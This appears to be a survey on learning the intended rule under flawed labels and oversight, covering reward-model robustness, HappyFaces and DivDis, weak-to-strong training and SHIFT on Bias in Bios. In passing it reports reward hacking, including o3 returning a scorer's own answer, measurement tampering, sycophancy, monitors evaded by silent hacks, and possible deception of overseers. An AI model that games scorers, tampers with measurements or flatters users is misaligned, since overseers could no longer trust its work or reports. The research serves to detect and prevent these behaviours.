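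CROME, a method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), doesn't require anyone to know the spurious cue. It trains the reward model on two kinds of artificial examples. In one, the real quality of the answer changes, and the model learns to respond to the change. In the other, only irrelevant features change, and the model learns to ignore them. Reward models trained this way did better on reWordBench, which tests for reliance on spurious cues, and also picked better answers in best-of-N selection, where the reward model chooses among several samples. In this case, the improvement on a fixed test did carry over to some optimization, though best-of-N is a mild form because the model that writes the answers never learns from the scores. RRM, which *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes among earlier methods, also adds training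 examples that run against the misleading feature, much like adding conflict cases to Waterbirds.

*HARVE* (2026) takes an approach closer to last-layer retraining. Many reward models turn an answer into a list of numbers h and calculate the reward as w · h, where w is a list of weights. HARVE compares good answers with hacked ones to find the directions in h that are associated with hacking. It then removes the part of w that lies along those directions:

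w′ = w − UUᵀw

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the hacking directions. After the edit, moving an answer along any of them no longer changes its reward. The method needs only a small set of paired examples and no further training. The researchers tested it on 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of hacking and report that it made eight reward models more robust while preserving their general ability. Before the edit, the models had failed severely on particular subcategories, so sorting the test by type of hack was useful in the same way as groups are in Waterbirds.

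Their analysis also suggests that isolated surface cues don't capture reward hacking very well, because it seems to involve several directions at once. That makes it less like an image background than the stock-phrase experiments imply. Because the 1,203 pairs are fixed, they can show that a reward model no longer rewards known patterns, but a model trained against the edited reward model might exploit a direction that the pairs didn't include. Using several reward models together has a similar limit. The factored reward model paper by Yang and colleagues cites earlier work that found such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

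None of these robustness methods would have stopped o3 from returning the scorer's own answer, because the scorer was ordinary code with no learned cue to remove. The remedy was to repair the code. They could still help with AI monitors that look for such cheating, since a monitor may rely on telltale wording and miss a hack that the model carries out silently. A fixed dataset of tampering could measure that weakness if the silent cases were labelled correctly, but it couldn't show what a model would learn to do once the monitor's verdicts affected its reward.

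## HappyFaces and training labels that fit two rules

If an overseer leaves conflict cases out of training because their labels can't be trusted, the remaining labels fit both the intended rule and the spurious cue. In 2022, the company Aligned AI released an image benchmark for this situation and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*.

Each picture in the HappyFaces benchmark shows a smiling or non-smiling face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". A network could fit these labels by reading either the expression or the word, and ordinary training might well favour the word because it is more prominent. The labels don't determine how the network should classify a smiling face marked "SAD", since its designers might have wanted either an emotion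 detector or a text reader.

The algorithm also gets unlabelled pictures with all four combinations, and it has to learn both classifiers. A person then classifies one face on which the classifiers disagree, and this is used to choose between them. Aligned AI calls this concept extrapolation, or extending a concept beyond the situations in which an AI learned it. HappyFaces is a simplified version of a harder task, in which an AI notices by itself that its goal has become ambiguous and asks people what they meant.

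*Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) had already used training pictures from CelebA in which two attributes always matched. Its method was meant only to flag test pictures in which the attributes conflicted, without learning both rules.

### Scores and the 75% baseline

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures that are conflict cases, where the expression and the word don't match. A lower mix rate makes the task harder because the algorithm gets fewer of these pictures. One of the benchmark's two scores is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test pictures right. The other is average accuracy over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect algorithm scores 1.

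Half of the test pictures are conflict cases, so an algorithm can score 75% without separating the rules. If both classifiers learned to read the word, one would be right every time and the other would be right half the time, for an average of 75%. Two classifiers that got every matching picture right and guessed on the conflict cases would also score 75%.

Aligned AI's best reported results were 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and a normalized area of 0.903 over the 0–30% range. If the classifiers made no mistakes on matching pictures, these scores would mean they got 85% and about 81% of the conflict cases right, respectively. Both figures are well above guessing, though less impressive than the headline scores.

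### How DivDis learns two rules

Aligned AI compared its own method with DivDis, which comes from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis works in four steps:

1. Build a network with shared features and two or more output heads, each of which gives its own answer.
2. Train every head to predict the labels of the labelled pictures.
3. During the same training, run the heads on the unlabelled pictures and penalize them if one head's answers help to predict another's.
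4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The penalty in the third step is the mutual information between two heads:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures on which one head answers a and the other answers b, p(a) is the share on which the first head answers a, and p(b) is the share on which the second answers b. The penalty is zero when the heads' answers are statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't work as well, because one head could rely on the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture. An optional extra penalty discourages a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture.

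DivDis works best near a 50% mix rate because that is where the correct rules are themselves independent. If each rule splits the pictures evenly, the correct pair incurs these penalties:

| Mix rate | Penalty on the correct pair of rules |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

At a 10% mix rate, the correct rules disagree on a tenth of the pictures, but evenly split heads could remove the penalty only by disagreeing on half of them. At least one head would then give a wrong answer on at least 40% of the pictures, though not necessarily the same head each time.

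### Waterbirds without labelled conflict cases

In a comment on the HappyFaces post, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave pointed out that Waterbirds is similar, except that the correlation in its training set is imperfect rather than perfect. The Waterbirds training set includes 240 correctly labelled conflict cases that a model can learn from, while HappyFaces has none. Gleave added that filtering Waterbirds to make its correlation perfect would give an equally challenging but more natural dataset.

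Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on just such a dataset, Waterbirds-CC, whose training pictures all show birds on the matching background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| JTT | 26.5% |
| Better of two independently trained models, chosen with a few labels | 36.0% |
| GroupDRO | 47.1% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

GroupDRO and JTT do worse than guessing because they have no conflict cases to reweight. DivDis had the advantage of unlabelled validation pictures, half of which are conflict cases, its ideal mix rate. Still, it needed few labels, and with four labelled pictures it beat last-layer retraining with 128. Unlike Zaazou and Thomas's method, DivDis doesn't require anyone to know the cue until it is time to choose between the heads.

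DivDis has a smaller advantage on ordinary Waterbirds. When researchers choose settings by worst-group accuracy, it scores 85.6%, about the same as JTT. When they use average accuracy, its score falls to 81.0%, a much smaller drop than JTT's.

### Results since 2022

Later tests were less favourable to DivDis. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with D-BAT, which trains two models to disagree on every unlabelled example. The test images joined a handwritten digit to a car or a truck. DivDis did best at a 50% mix rate and D-BAT at 100%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other rates. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods did no better than guessing.

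Switching from the best architecture and pretraining to the second best also lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis with the second-best choice reached only 49.4% accuracy in its worst group, and increasing the number of heads from two to five didn't help.

Benoit and colleagues also proved that disagreement alone can't guarantee success. For N unlabelled examples, there can be 2N − 1 rules that all do no better than guessing, even though any two of them agree on at most half of the examples. So the network must already have some tendency to learn the intended rule.

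*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the approach less dependent on the mix rate. Its method, ACE, picks the unlabelled examples on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only those examples. The user sets a minimum mix rate, which determines how many examples ACE picks. Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct rules get the lowest possible penalty if this minimum is no higher than the true rate.

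Across six datasets, which didn't include HappyFaces, ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true mix rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. So the user still needs a rough idea of how common conflicts are. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimums and choosing the highest one that doesn't make the loss on held-out data much worse. This looks promising, but they chose their cut-off using the true mix rates and test results, which a real user wouldn't have.

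### The clustering objection

A commenter named Koen objected that HappyFaces has more to do with clustering unlabelled data than with handling unfamiliar situations. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, then use the labelled pictures to identify two of them as "smiling with HAPPY" and "not smiling with SAD". That leaves only two ways to assign one of the remaining clusters to each label, and these give the two classifiers. Koen didn't expect this simple version to win the benchmark, since it makes poor use of the labels.

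Aligned AI replied that it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring, in which a tool alerts engineers when features that used to appear together no longer do. Koen accepted this. The objection still matters for oversight, because the HappyFaces images fall into visibly different groups by word and expression, whereas an assistant's answers may cluster by whether they agree with the user but not necessarily by whether they are true.

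Someone could use prior knowledge to crop each picture and separate the face from the word, but the benchmark's rules would treat this as cheating. In the discussion, Koen remarked that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include such knowledge. An overseer who already knows the cue should certainly use it, and the benchmark is most relevant to overseers who don't know it.

### Applying the method to sycophancy

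If a developer has ratings only from conversations in which the user was right, the ratings fit two rules, as in HappyFaces. One rule rewards truth and the other rewards agreement with the user. Unlabelled conversations in which the rules conflict should be easy to find, because many users are mistaken. If one conversation in 20 is a conflict, as in the earlier example, the mix rate is 5%, half the rate at which Aligned AI reported its 0.925. Reward hacking is harder to address, because an exploit that no model has found yet won't appear in the unlabelled data either.

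The number of candidate rules is a bigger problem. HappyFaces has two by design, but ratings might also fit rules such as "sound confident" or "write at length". Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a task with four rules, using pictures that each combined four smaller images. With four heads, DivDis learned the rule for handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Its best head reached 53.4% on the hardest rule, which was based on photographs of objects. Guessing would give 50%, and the upper bound was 68.7%. If truth is harder to learn than the other rules, the method may miss it.

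A classifier can also have low accuracy on expressions because it is bad at recognizing smiles, rather than because it learned the wrong rule, and HappyFaces scores don't distinguish the two. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, draws a similar distinction between an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal and one that loses its abilities in a new setting, for example because the contrast of the game's images has changed.

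The method could help overseers most in choosing between the heads. The developer needs only a few correct labels and can pick conflicts that are easy to check, such as cases where a user gets a simple sum wrong. DivDis normally selects the examples on which the heads disagree most. Those may not be the easiest for a person to label, but a developer could select different ones.

If the overseer isn't reliable on the chosen questions, asking more such questions may make things worse. Suppose the developer asks nine questions and goes with the majority answer, and the overseer's errors are independent. An overseer who is wrong 20% of the time would lead the developer to the wrong rule about 2% of the time, but with one who is wrong 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of 40 errors in 50 conflicts, that rises to 98%.

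Labels on easy questions also fit both "say what is true" and "say what the overseer believes", because the two rules give different answers only when the overseer is wrong. In those cases, the overseer would prefer the second rule's answer. Inspecting what each head relies on might reveal which rule it follows, but asking the overseer to judge the head's answers would not.

### One problem or two

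Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI argues that misgeneralization and misspecification are versions of the same problem, because in both the designer has failed to convey to the AI what they meant. This has some practical support, since a developer who knows which examples have unreliable labels can treat them as unlabelled, which turns a problem of wrong labels into one like HappyFaces.

Daniels and colleagues did this with measurement tampering, in which an AI interferes with the measurements people use to judge its work. They trained on trusted data, whose measurements were known to be accurate, and ignored the measurements in the untrusted data. On one of two datasets, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method at telling real successes from faked ones. On the other, it clearly beat the simple baselines but was not the best method.

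Shah and colleagues treat labels that fit two rules and labels that are wrong as separate problems, and the distinction matters when nobody knows which labels to discard. In HappyFaces, the intended rule fits every label, so an algorithm that looks for rules consistent with the labels can find it. If the overseer has mislabelled the cases where the rules disagree, the intended rule no longer fits every label, and the same algorithm may reject it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that DivDis won't find diverse rules when only one can fit the training data well.

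A few wrong labels don't necessarily prevent a model from learning the intended rule. Daniels and colleagues trained both heads on the ordinary Waterbirds labels, which identify the bird. If the designers had wanted to classify backgrounds instead, those labels would be wrong on every conflict case, which is 5% of the training pictures. ACE with a minimum mix rate of 50% still produced a head that classified backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% when that head had correct background labels. Accuracy was only 74.0% with a minimum of 10%, and 72.9% with DivDis.

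This is encouraging, although backgrounds are easy to learn and the wrong labels were few. Someone would still have to choose the right head. If the overseer who mislabelled the conflict cases chose with the same judgement, they would pick the head that had learned to classify birds.

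## Waterbirds labelled by a weaker model

Researchers can bring Waterbirds closer to flawed oversight by replacing its labels with a weaker network's guesses. A network trained on the usual skewed images mislabels many waterbirds on land, so a stronger network trained on its guesses gets wrong labels in just those cases, where the background conflicts with the bird. The researchers keep the correct labels to score the stronger network. The design comes from a 2023 OpenAI study of language models.

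### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models were available to test, so a weak model took the place of the people:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
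3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find its ceiling.

They scored the student by the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that it closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test examples with correct labels. A student that matches its teacher scores 0%, one that reaches its ceiling scores 100%, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0%.

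A student can beat its teacher because it learned a great deal in pretraining, and the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the task closest to real oversight, which was predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues also tried an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

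The researchers ran one experiment on images. The teacher, a 2012 image network called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 ImageNet pictures. The students were two DINO networks, which had already learned from pictures without labels. The researchers trained only a last layer on top of them.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
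| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The second student was more accurate but recovered less of the gap, because its ceiling was much higher. The measure is useful for comparing methods on one pair of models, but across pairs it can give a more accurate student a lower score.

### The pattern of the teacher's mistakes

Two teachers with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. In one test, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy the teacher's mistakes exactly and hardly improved on it. In another, the researchers randomly flipped some correct labels until the set matched that teacher's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

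They then combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher that the student could copy. The student ended up about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips. It removed the noise but kept the systematic label errors, which matter most in oversight.

A more extreme test added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to each question, or the same line with "incorrect", depending on the teacher's label. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from around 80% to under 5% with it. This test is closer to sycophancy than anything in Waterbirds, since the student can read the overseer's opinion and fit every label by repeating it.

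Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their main results might be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they could easily learn to imitate human mistakes. The students in their experiments had no comparable experience of small models' mistakes, and the larger students copied fewer of them. Second, the pretraining text probably contained human answers to similar questions, which may make the students' knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge that no person has written down. The DINO experiment avoids this second problem because those networks were pretrained without labels.

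Some evidence from human overseers supports the first worry. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which pretrained models far outperform people. Five annotators labelled the test examples with perfect consistency but only 60% accuracy, and prompting a model with such labels did not bring out its full ability. A model should be able to copy such consistent errors fairly easily.

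Students also tended to improve early in training and then get worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes, especially when the teacher was much weaker. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that point requires correct labels, so Burns and colleagues called this cheating and didn't count it as a method, though using correct labels to decide when to stop is normal in Waterbirds research.

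After training a student on the teacher's labels, they refitted its last layer with correct labels and reached 78% accuracy. The same refit gave 72% on a model that had not been trained on the teacher's labels, and training a whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Their one direct link to the bird pictures was to compare this result with the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that a network trained on biased data can still have good features for the intended task. If that holds for oversight, training on flawed labels could give a model much of what it needs before an expert supplies any reliable ones.

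### Conflict cases in two sets of data

Burns and colleagues described their problem as removing a bias that nobody has identified. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied the same kind of training with a bias they could control. They call the conflict cases the minority group, and they vary its share in two places:

- η_ℓ is the share of conflict cases in the labelled data that the teacher learns from.
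- η_u is the share in the unlabelled data that the teacher then labels for the student.

The standard Waterbirds training set has a share of 0.05, and a balanced set has 0.5. A third share, η_t, describes the test data.

Their two main theorems give the expected squared error of the teacher and the student when both predict a number by linear regression. Core features determine the right answer, and group features reveal whether an example is a conflict case. Each network has the core features but mixes them with some group features. As the number of core features and the amount of data grow in proportion, the errors approach:

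teacher: c · [ p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ² ]

student: c · [ p_TS + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² / σ² ] + a small term

The factor c is the amount of noise in the teacher's labelled data times the number of core features per labelled example. The number p_T is one plus the number of group features the teacher mixes in, and p_TS is one plus the overlap between the two networks' group features. The vectors μ_T and μ_S measure how differently each network represents the two groups, σ² is the variation within a group, and the matrix Ξ describes the overlap. The small term shrinks as the teacher labels more data for the student.

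The result is easier to see when the group features don't overlap at all. Then Ξ is zero, p_TS is 1, and the student's error simplifies to:

student: c · [ 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ² ]

The student in effect averages the teacher's mistakes over the examples it learns from. The mistakes cancel best when those examples have the same mix of groups as the teacher's own training data. Suppose p_T is 2, ‖μ_T‖²/σ² is 10, and half the test examples are conflict cases. The errors, in multiples of c, are then:

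| Conflict cases in the teacher's data | Conflict cases in the student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The student beats its teacher when the two shares match and it has enough data, a result that Liu, Dong and Lei proved in general. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than its teacher even with unlimited unlabelled data, as in the third row. In the second row, the student still beats a biased teacher, but balancing the student's data has tripled its error. The best share for the student can differ from the teacher's if the two networks represent the groups similarly.

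### Balancing the student's data

Liu, Dong and Lei tested these predictions on real pictures, using five pretrained image networks arranged into ten pairs of teacher and student. As in the DINO experiment, they trained only the last layers. Besides Waterbirds, they used three datasets:

- BFFHQ contains faces. Nearly all the women are young and nearly all the men are old, with only 0.5% exceptions.
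- BG-COCO, which they made themselves, has cats in living rooms and dining rooms and dogs in parks, with 5% exceptions.
- ImageNet-9 has nine classes of object. In the skewed version every background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the balanced version the backgrounds are random.

One set of teachers was trained on balanced data and another on data as skewed as the original training sets. The share of conflict cases in the students' data was then raised. The table gives the number of pairs, out of ten, that changed in the direction the theory predicts. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

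| Dataset | Balanced teacher: average accuracy rose | Balanced teacher: worst-group accuracy rose | Biased teacher: average accuracy fell | Biased teacher: worst-group accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

With a balanced teacher, more conflict cases helped almost every student. With a biased teacher, students trained on equally skewed data did better on average than their teachers, but balancing the students' data reduced this gain. This goes against the usual advice to balance the groups, probably because balancing added the pictures that a biased teacher is most likely to mislabel.

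This tendency has plenty of exceptions. On Waterbirds, two of the ten students improved or held steady on their worst group after balancing. The ten pairs also share five networks, so they are not ten independent tests. But the same pattern appeared on all four datasets, and the theory had predicted it.

A developer could make an assistant worse in the same way by collecting more conversations with mistaken users and sending them to raters who tend to reward agreement. In the earlier example of 50 conflicts, giving them extra weight did harm only if the overseer was wrong on more than half of them. The regression theory has no such threshold, because a mismatch in group proportions adds to the student's error even when the teacher's mistakes aren't biased in any direction.

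Other kinds of mismatch can be just as damaging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet on clean pictures, then had it label pictures with added blur, noise and other corruptions. The DINO student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of 19 types of corruption. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each, starting with the pictures on which they all agree. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without using any correct labels. It might do less well if the teachers had all learned from the same skewed set of bird pictures, since they could agree on a wrong answer.

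### Retraining on confident answers

Liu, Dong and Lei propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After the student has learned from the teacher, they pick out the pictures on which the student is most confident and retrain it on those alone, still with the teacher's labels. They also change the loss to:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. The ordinary loss is 6.6 times as large when p is 1% as when p is 50%. With q at 0.7, the loss is only 2.5 times as large, so training pushes the student less strongly towards labels that it considers very unlikely.

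They tried the method in the two mismatched settings, a biased teacher with balanced unlabelled data and a balanced teacher with biased unlabelled data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, setting and pair of networks, and the three exceptions all involved a biased teacher. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21.14% in relative terms, which would take a student from 50% to about 61%. The rise was 32.15% with a biased teacher and 10.12% with a balanced one. Gains were much smaller on BFFHQ (3.81%) and BG-COCO (7.73%).

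An older method achieved most of the improvement on Waterbirds. With a biased teacher, the 2023 confidence loss came within 3.41 points of the new method in the worst group, which implies a relative rise of almost 29%. Burns and colleagues had tried the same modified loss on language tasks and found no benefit. They also tried selecting confident examples, though by the teacher's confidence, and this helped only when the labels were just around 60% accurate.

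With a biased teacher, the selected pictures came almost entirely from the majority groups, and the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. The method therefore improves accuracy on conflict cases partly by removing them from training, whereas JTT repeats them many times. Removing them makes sense when their labels are the least reliable. But the remaining labels match the background about as well as the bird, as in HappyFaces, so the method relies on the student's existing tendency to classify by the bird.

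A language model's most confident answers may not follow the truth in this way. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting accurate answers from a model without reliable labels for the task. They showed a small Llama model one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem. When the prompt also said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. They didn't test weak-to-strong methods, but point out that these use similar confidence losses. Retraining an assistant on its most confident answers could therefore strengthen sycophancy if agreement is more prominent to the model than truth.

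The remedy also relied on information that an overseer might not have. Liu, Dong and Lei limited the selection to at most 60% of the pictures when the teacher was biased, which assumes that someone knows the teacher is biased. They took any validation pictures they needed from the test set, which was balanced and correctly labelled.

Some correct labels may be necessary. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that it isn't always possible to tell from unlabelled data whether a student has improved on its teacher. They construct two situations with the same inputs, teachers' labels and resulting students, but different unseen right answers. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's, and in the other it is 3 lower. The proof covers linear learners, which are similar to a last layer trained on fixed features. Li and Cai also show that the number of correct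 labels needed to choose among a few teachers doesn't have to grow with the size of the student's representation.

### Limited data and limited understanding

These experiments are closer to oversight than the standard use of Waterbirds. The labels on conflict cases are often wrong, and the mistakes follow a cue the student can detect. Backgrounds are easy to learn, which partly answers the worry that a weak model's mistakes are too hard for students to imitate. The correct answers are available for scoring, but the student can't train on them.

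The theory is further from oversight than the experiments are. It assumes that both networks' features are rich enough to give the right answer, so the teacher errs only because it has seen too few labelled examples. With unlimited data it would make no mistakes, even if only 5% of the examples were conflict cases. Its mistakes also have no consistent direction and would average out to zero over many versions of its training set. Networks trained on the real Waterbirds pictures are biased towards the label that matches the background, which is more like a rater who is biased towards agreement.

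Even so, a few hundred more correctly labelled images of waterbirds on land would probably fix most of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues give the example of people who can't follow a million lines of complicated code, and seeing more of it won't necessarily help them judge it better. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a case in which the teacher's labels stay biased, and finds that a student trained on them doesn't converge on the right answer.

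The comparison also favours the student. Liu, Dong and Lei chose datasets close to what their networks had seen in pretraining, because the method needs a student with useful features. One of the networks, CLIP, learned from captions, many of which presumably name birds. So answers leak into pretraining for at least some of the pairs, a problem the DINO experiment avoided.

The teacher also labels each picture before the student is trained and never sees the student's answers. So the student can copy the teacher's mistakes, but it can't make its answers more persuasive or search for answers that the teacher would wrongly approve. Burns and colleagues left a related test for future work, on whether a student used as a reward model holds up when another model optimizes against it. They also assumed that a pretrained model would have no long-term goals of its own and so no reason to deceive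 its overseer.

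## Bias in Bios and classifiers that give the same answers

An overseer who can't tell a model's good answers from its bad ones might still be able to look inside the model and see how it reaches them. *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Samuel Marks, 2024) proposes a simple problem for testing this idea. The overseer is given two classifiers that agree on every example the overseer can use, and has to find out which one does the intended task and which relies on something that happens to match it on those examples.

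More formally, let D be the full range of examples for the task and D_a the ambiguous part of it, where for every input x:

C₁(x) = C₂(x)

One classifier is more accurate than the other on D as a whole. The overseer must identify it without labelled examples from outside D_a, but may inspect each network's internal activations.

In the relaxed version, the overseer also gets unlabeled conflict cases. DivDis needs these for HappyFaces, and Marks puts measurement tampering detection in the same category. In the hard version, the overseer gets no conflict cases from the task, though it may use other text, such as a language model's pretraining data. Comparing the classifiers' answers on the available examples doesn't help in this version, because the answers are identical. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version because he isn't sure overseers will have many conflict cases.

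### Finding and removing the gender features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried a simple case of the hard version in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit every label using either profession or gender. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, which makes four groups, as in Waterbirds.

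The classifier was a single layer trained on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62% of the time. These figures imply it correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to see what the classifier relied on. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what activates a feature, which is rarely true of individual neurons.

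The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous biographies.
2. Have a person read the text that activates each influential feature most strongly, along with the words the feature makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the output layer on the same ambiguous biographies.

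In the first step, a feature's influence is the change in the classifier's error when that feature is switched off:

influence of feature i = error with feature i set to zero − ordinary error

Sixty-seven features passed the cut-off, and 55 of them seemed to concern gender. One was active on female names. Another had no clear pattern of activation but made words such as "himself" and "beard" more likely.

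| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT was as accurate on average as a classifier trained on balanced data, though about three points worse in its worst group. Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds needed a balanced set of labelled pictures, but here the researchers reused labels that fit both rules. This worked because the new layer no longer had access to most of the gender information. The person's judgements did as well on average as choosing 55 features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, and much better in the worst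 group.

Marks and colleagues point out that SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted cue in advance. But they built the training set around gender themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a person would notice an unexpected cue.

### Whether the autoencoder had seen conflict cases

A commenter on Marks's post questioned whether this was the hard version. The researchers had trained and interpreted the autoencoders on the Pile, a huge collection of ordinary text that must mention many male nurses and female professors. The commenter suspected that the features were understandable mostly because of these examples, which would put the experiment closer to the relaxed version.

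Marks replied that he strongly expected the ambiguous biographies alone to be enough for interpreting the features, because a person can see when a feature is active on female pronouns. The biographies couldn't strictly rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought that hypothesis was a bit crazy. He accepted that such hypotheses might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

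His reply is convincing about reading the features, but it doesn't show whether an autoencoder trained only on the ambiguous biographies would have separated gender from profession so cleanly. The commenter's point may matter more for oversight. Ordinary text has many examples of male nurses but far fewer true statements that almost nobody believes, so it would help less in separating truth from human opinion.

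### Deleting the gendered words

Tim Hua (2025) made a more damaging criticism in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. Ten of the 55 features came from the start of the network, where the model has only looked up each word separately. Hua removed only those ten and got most of the benefit. He also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text.

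| Change | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Removing only the 10 word-level features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Removing only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words and training again | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Deleting words therefore did about as well as SHIFT with retraining, and it needed no autoencoder. However, the last row uses an earlier layer of Pythia than the original experiment did. At the original layer, deleting the words gave only 86.5% on average.

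Hua concludes only that the dataset is too easy to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A commenter who accepted the criticism noted that SHIFT can still reveal a cue nobody has noticed, whereas someone has to know about gender before they can delete gendered words. The same commenter worried that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting words, in which case it could fail wherever deleting words fails. Removing the 45 other features raised accuracy by 22 points, which is some evidence against this, though not strong evidence. Sycophancy would be a much better test, because no list of words separates agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong.

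### Larger models and automatic judges

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 30 and 130 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, average | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
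| Ordinary training | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Linear probing | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
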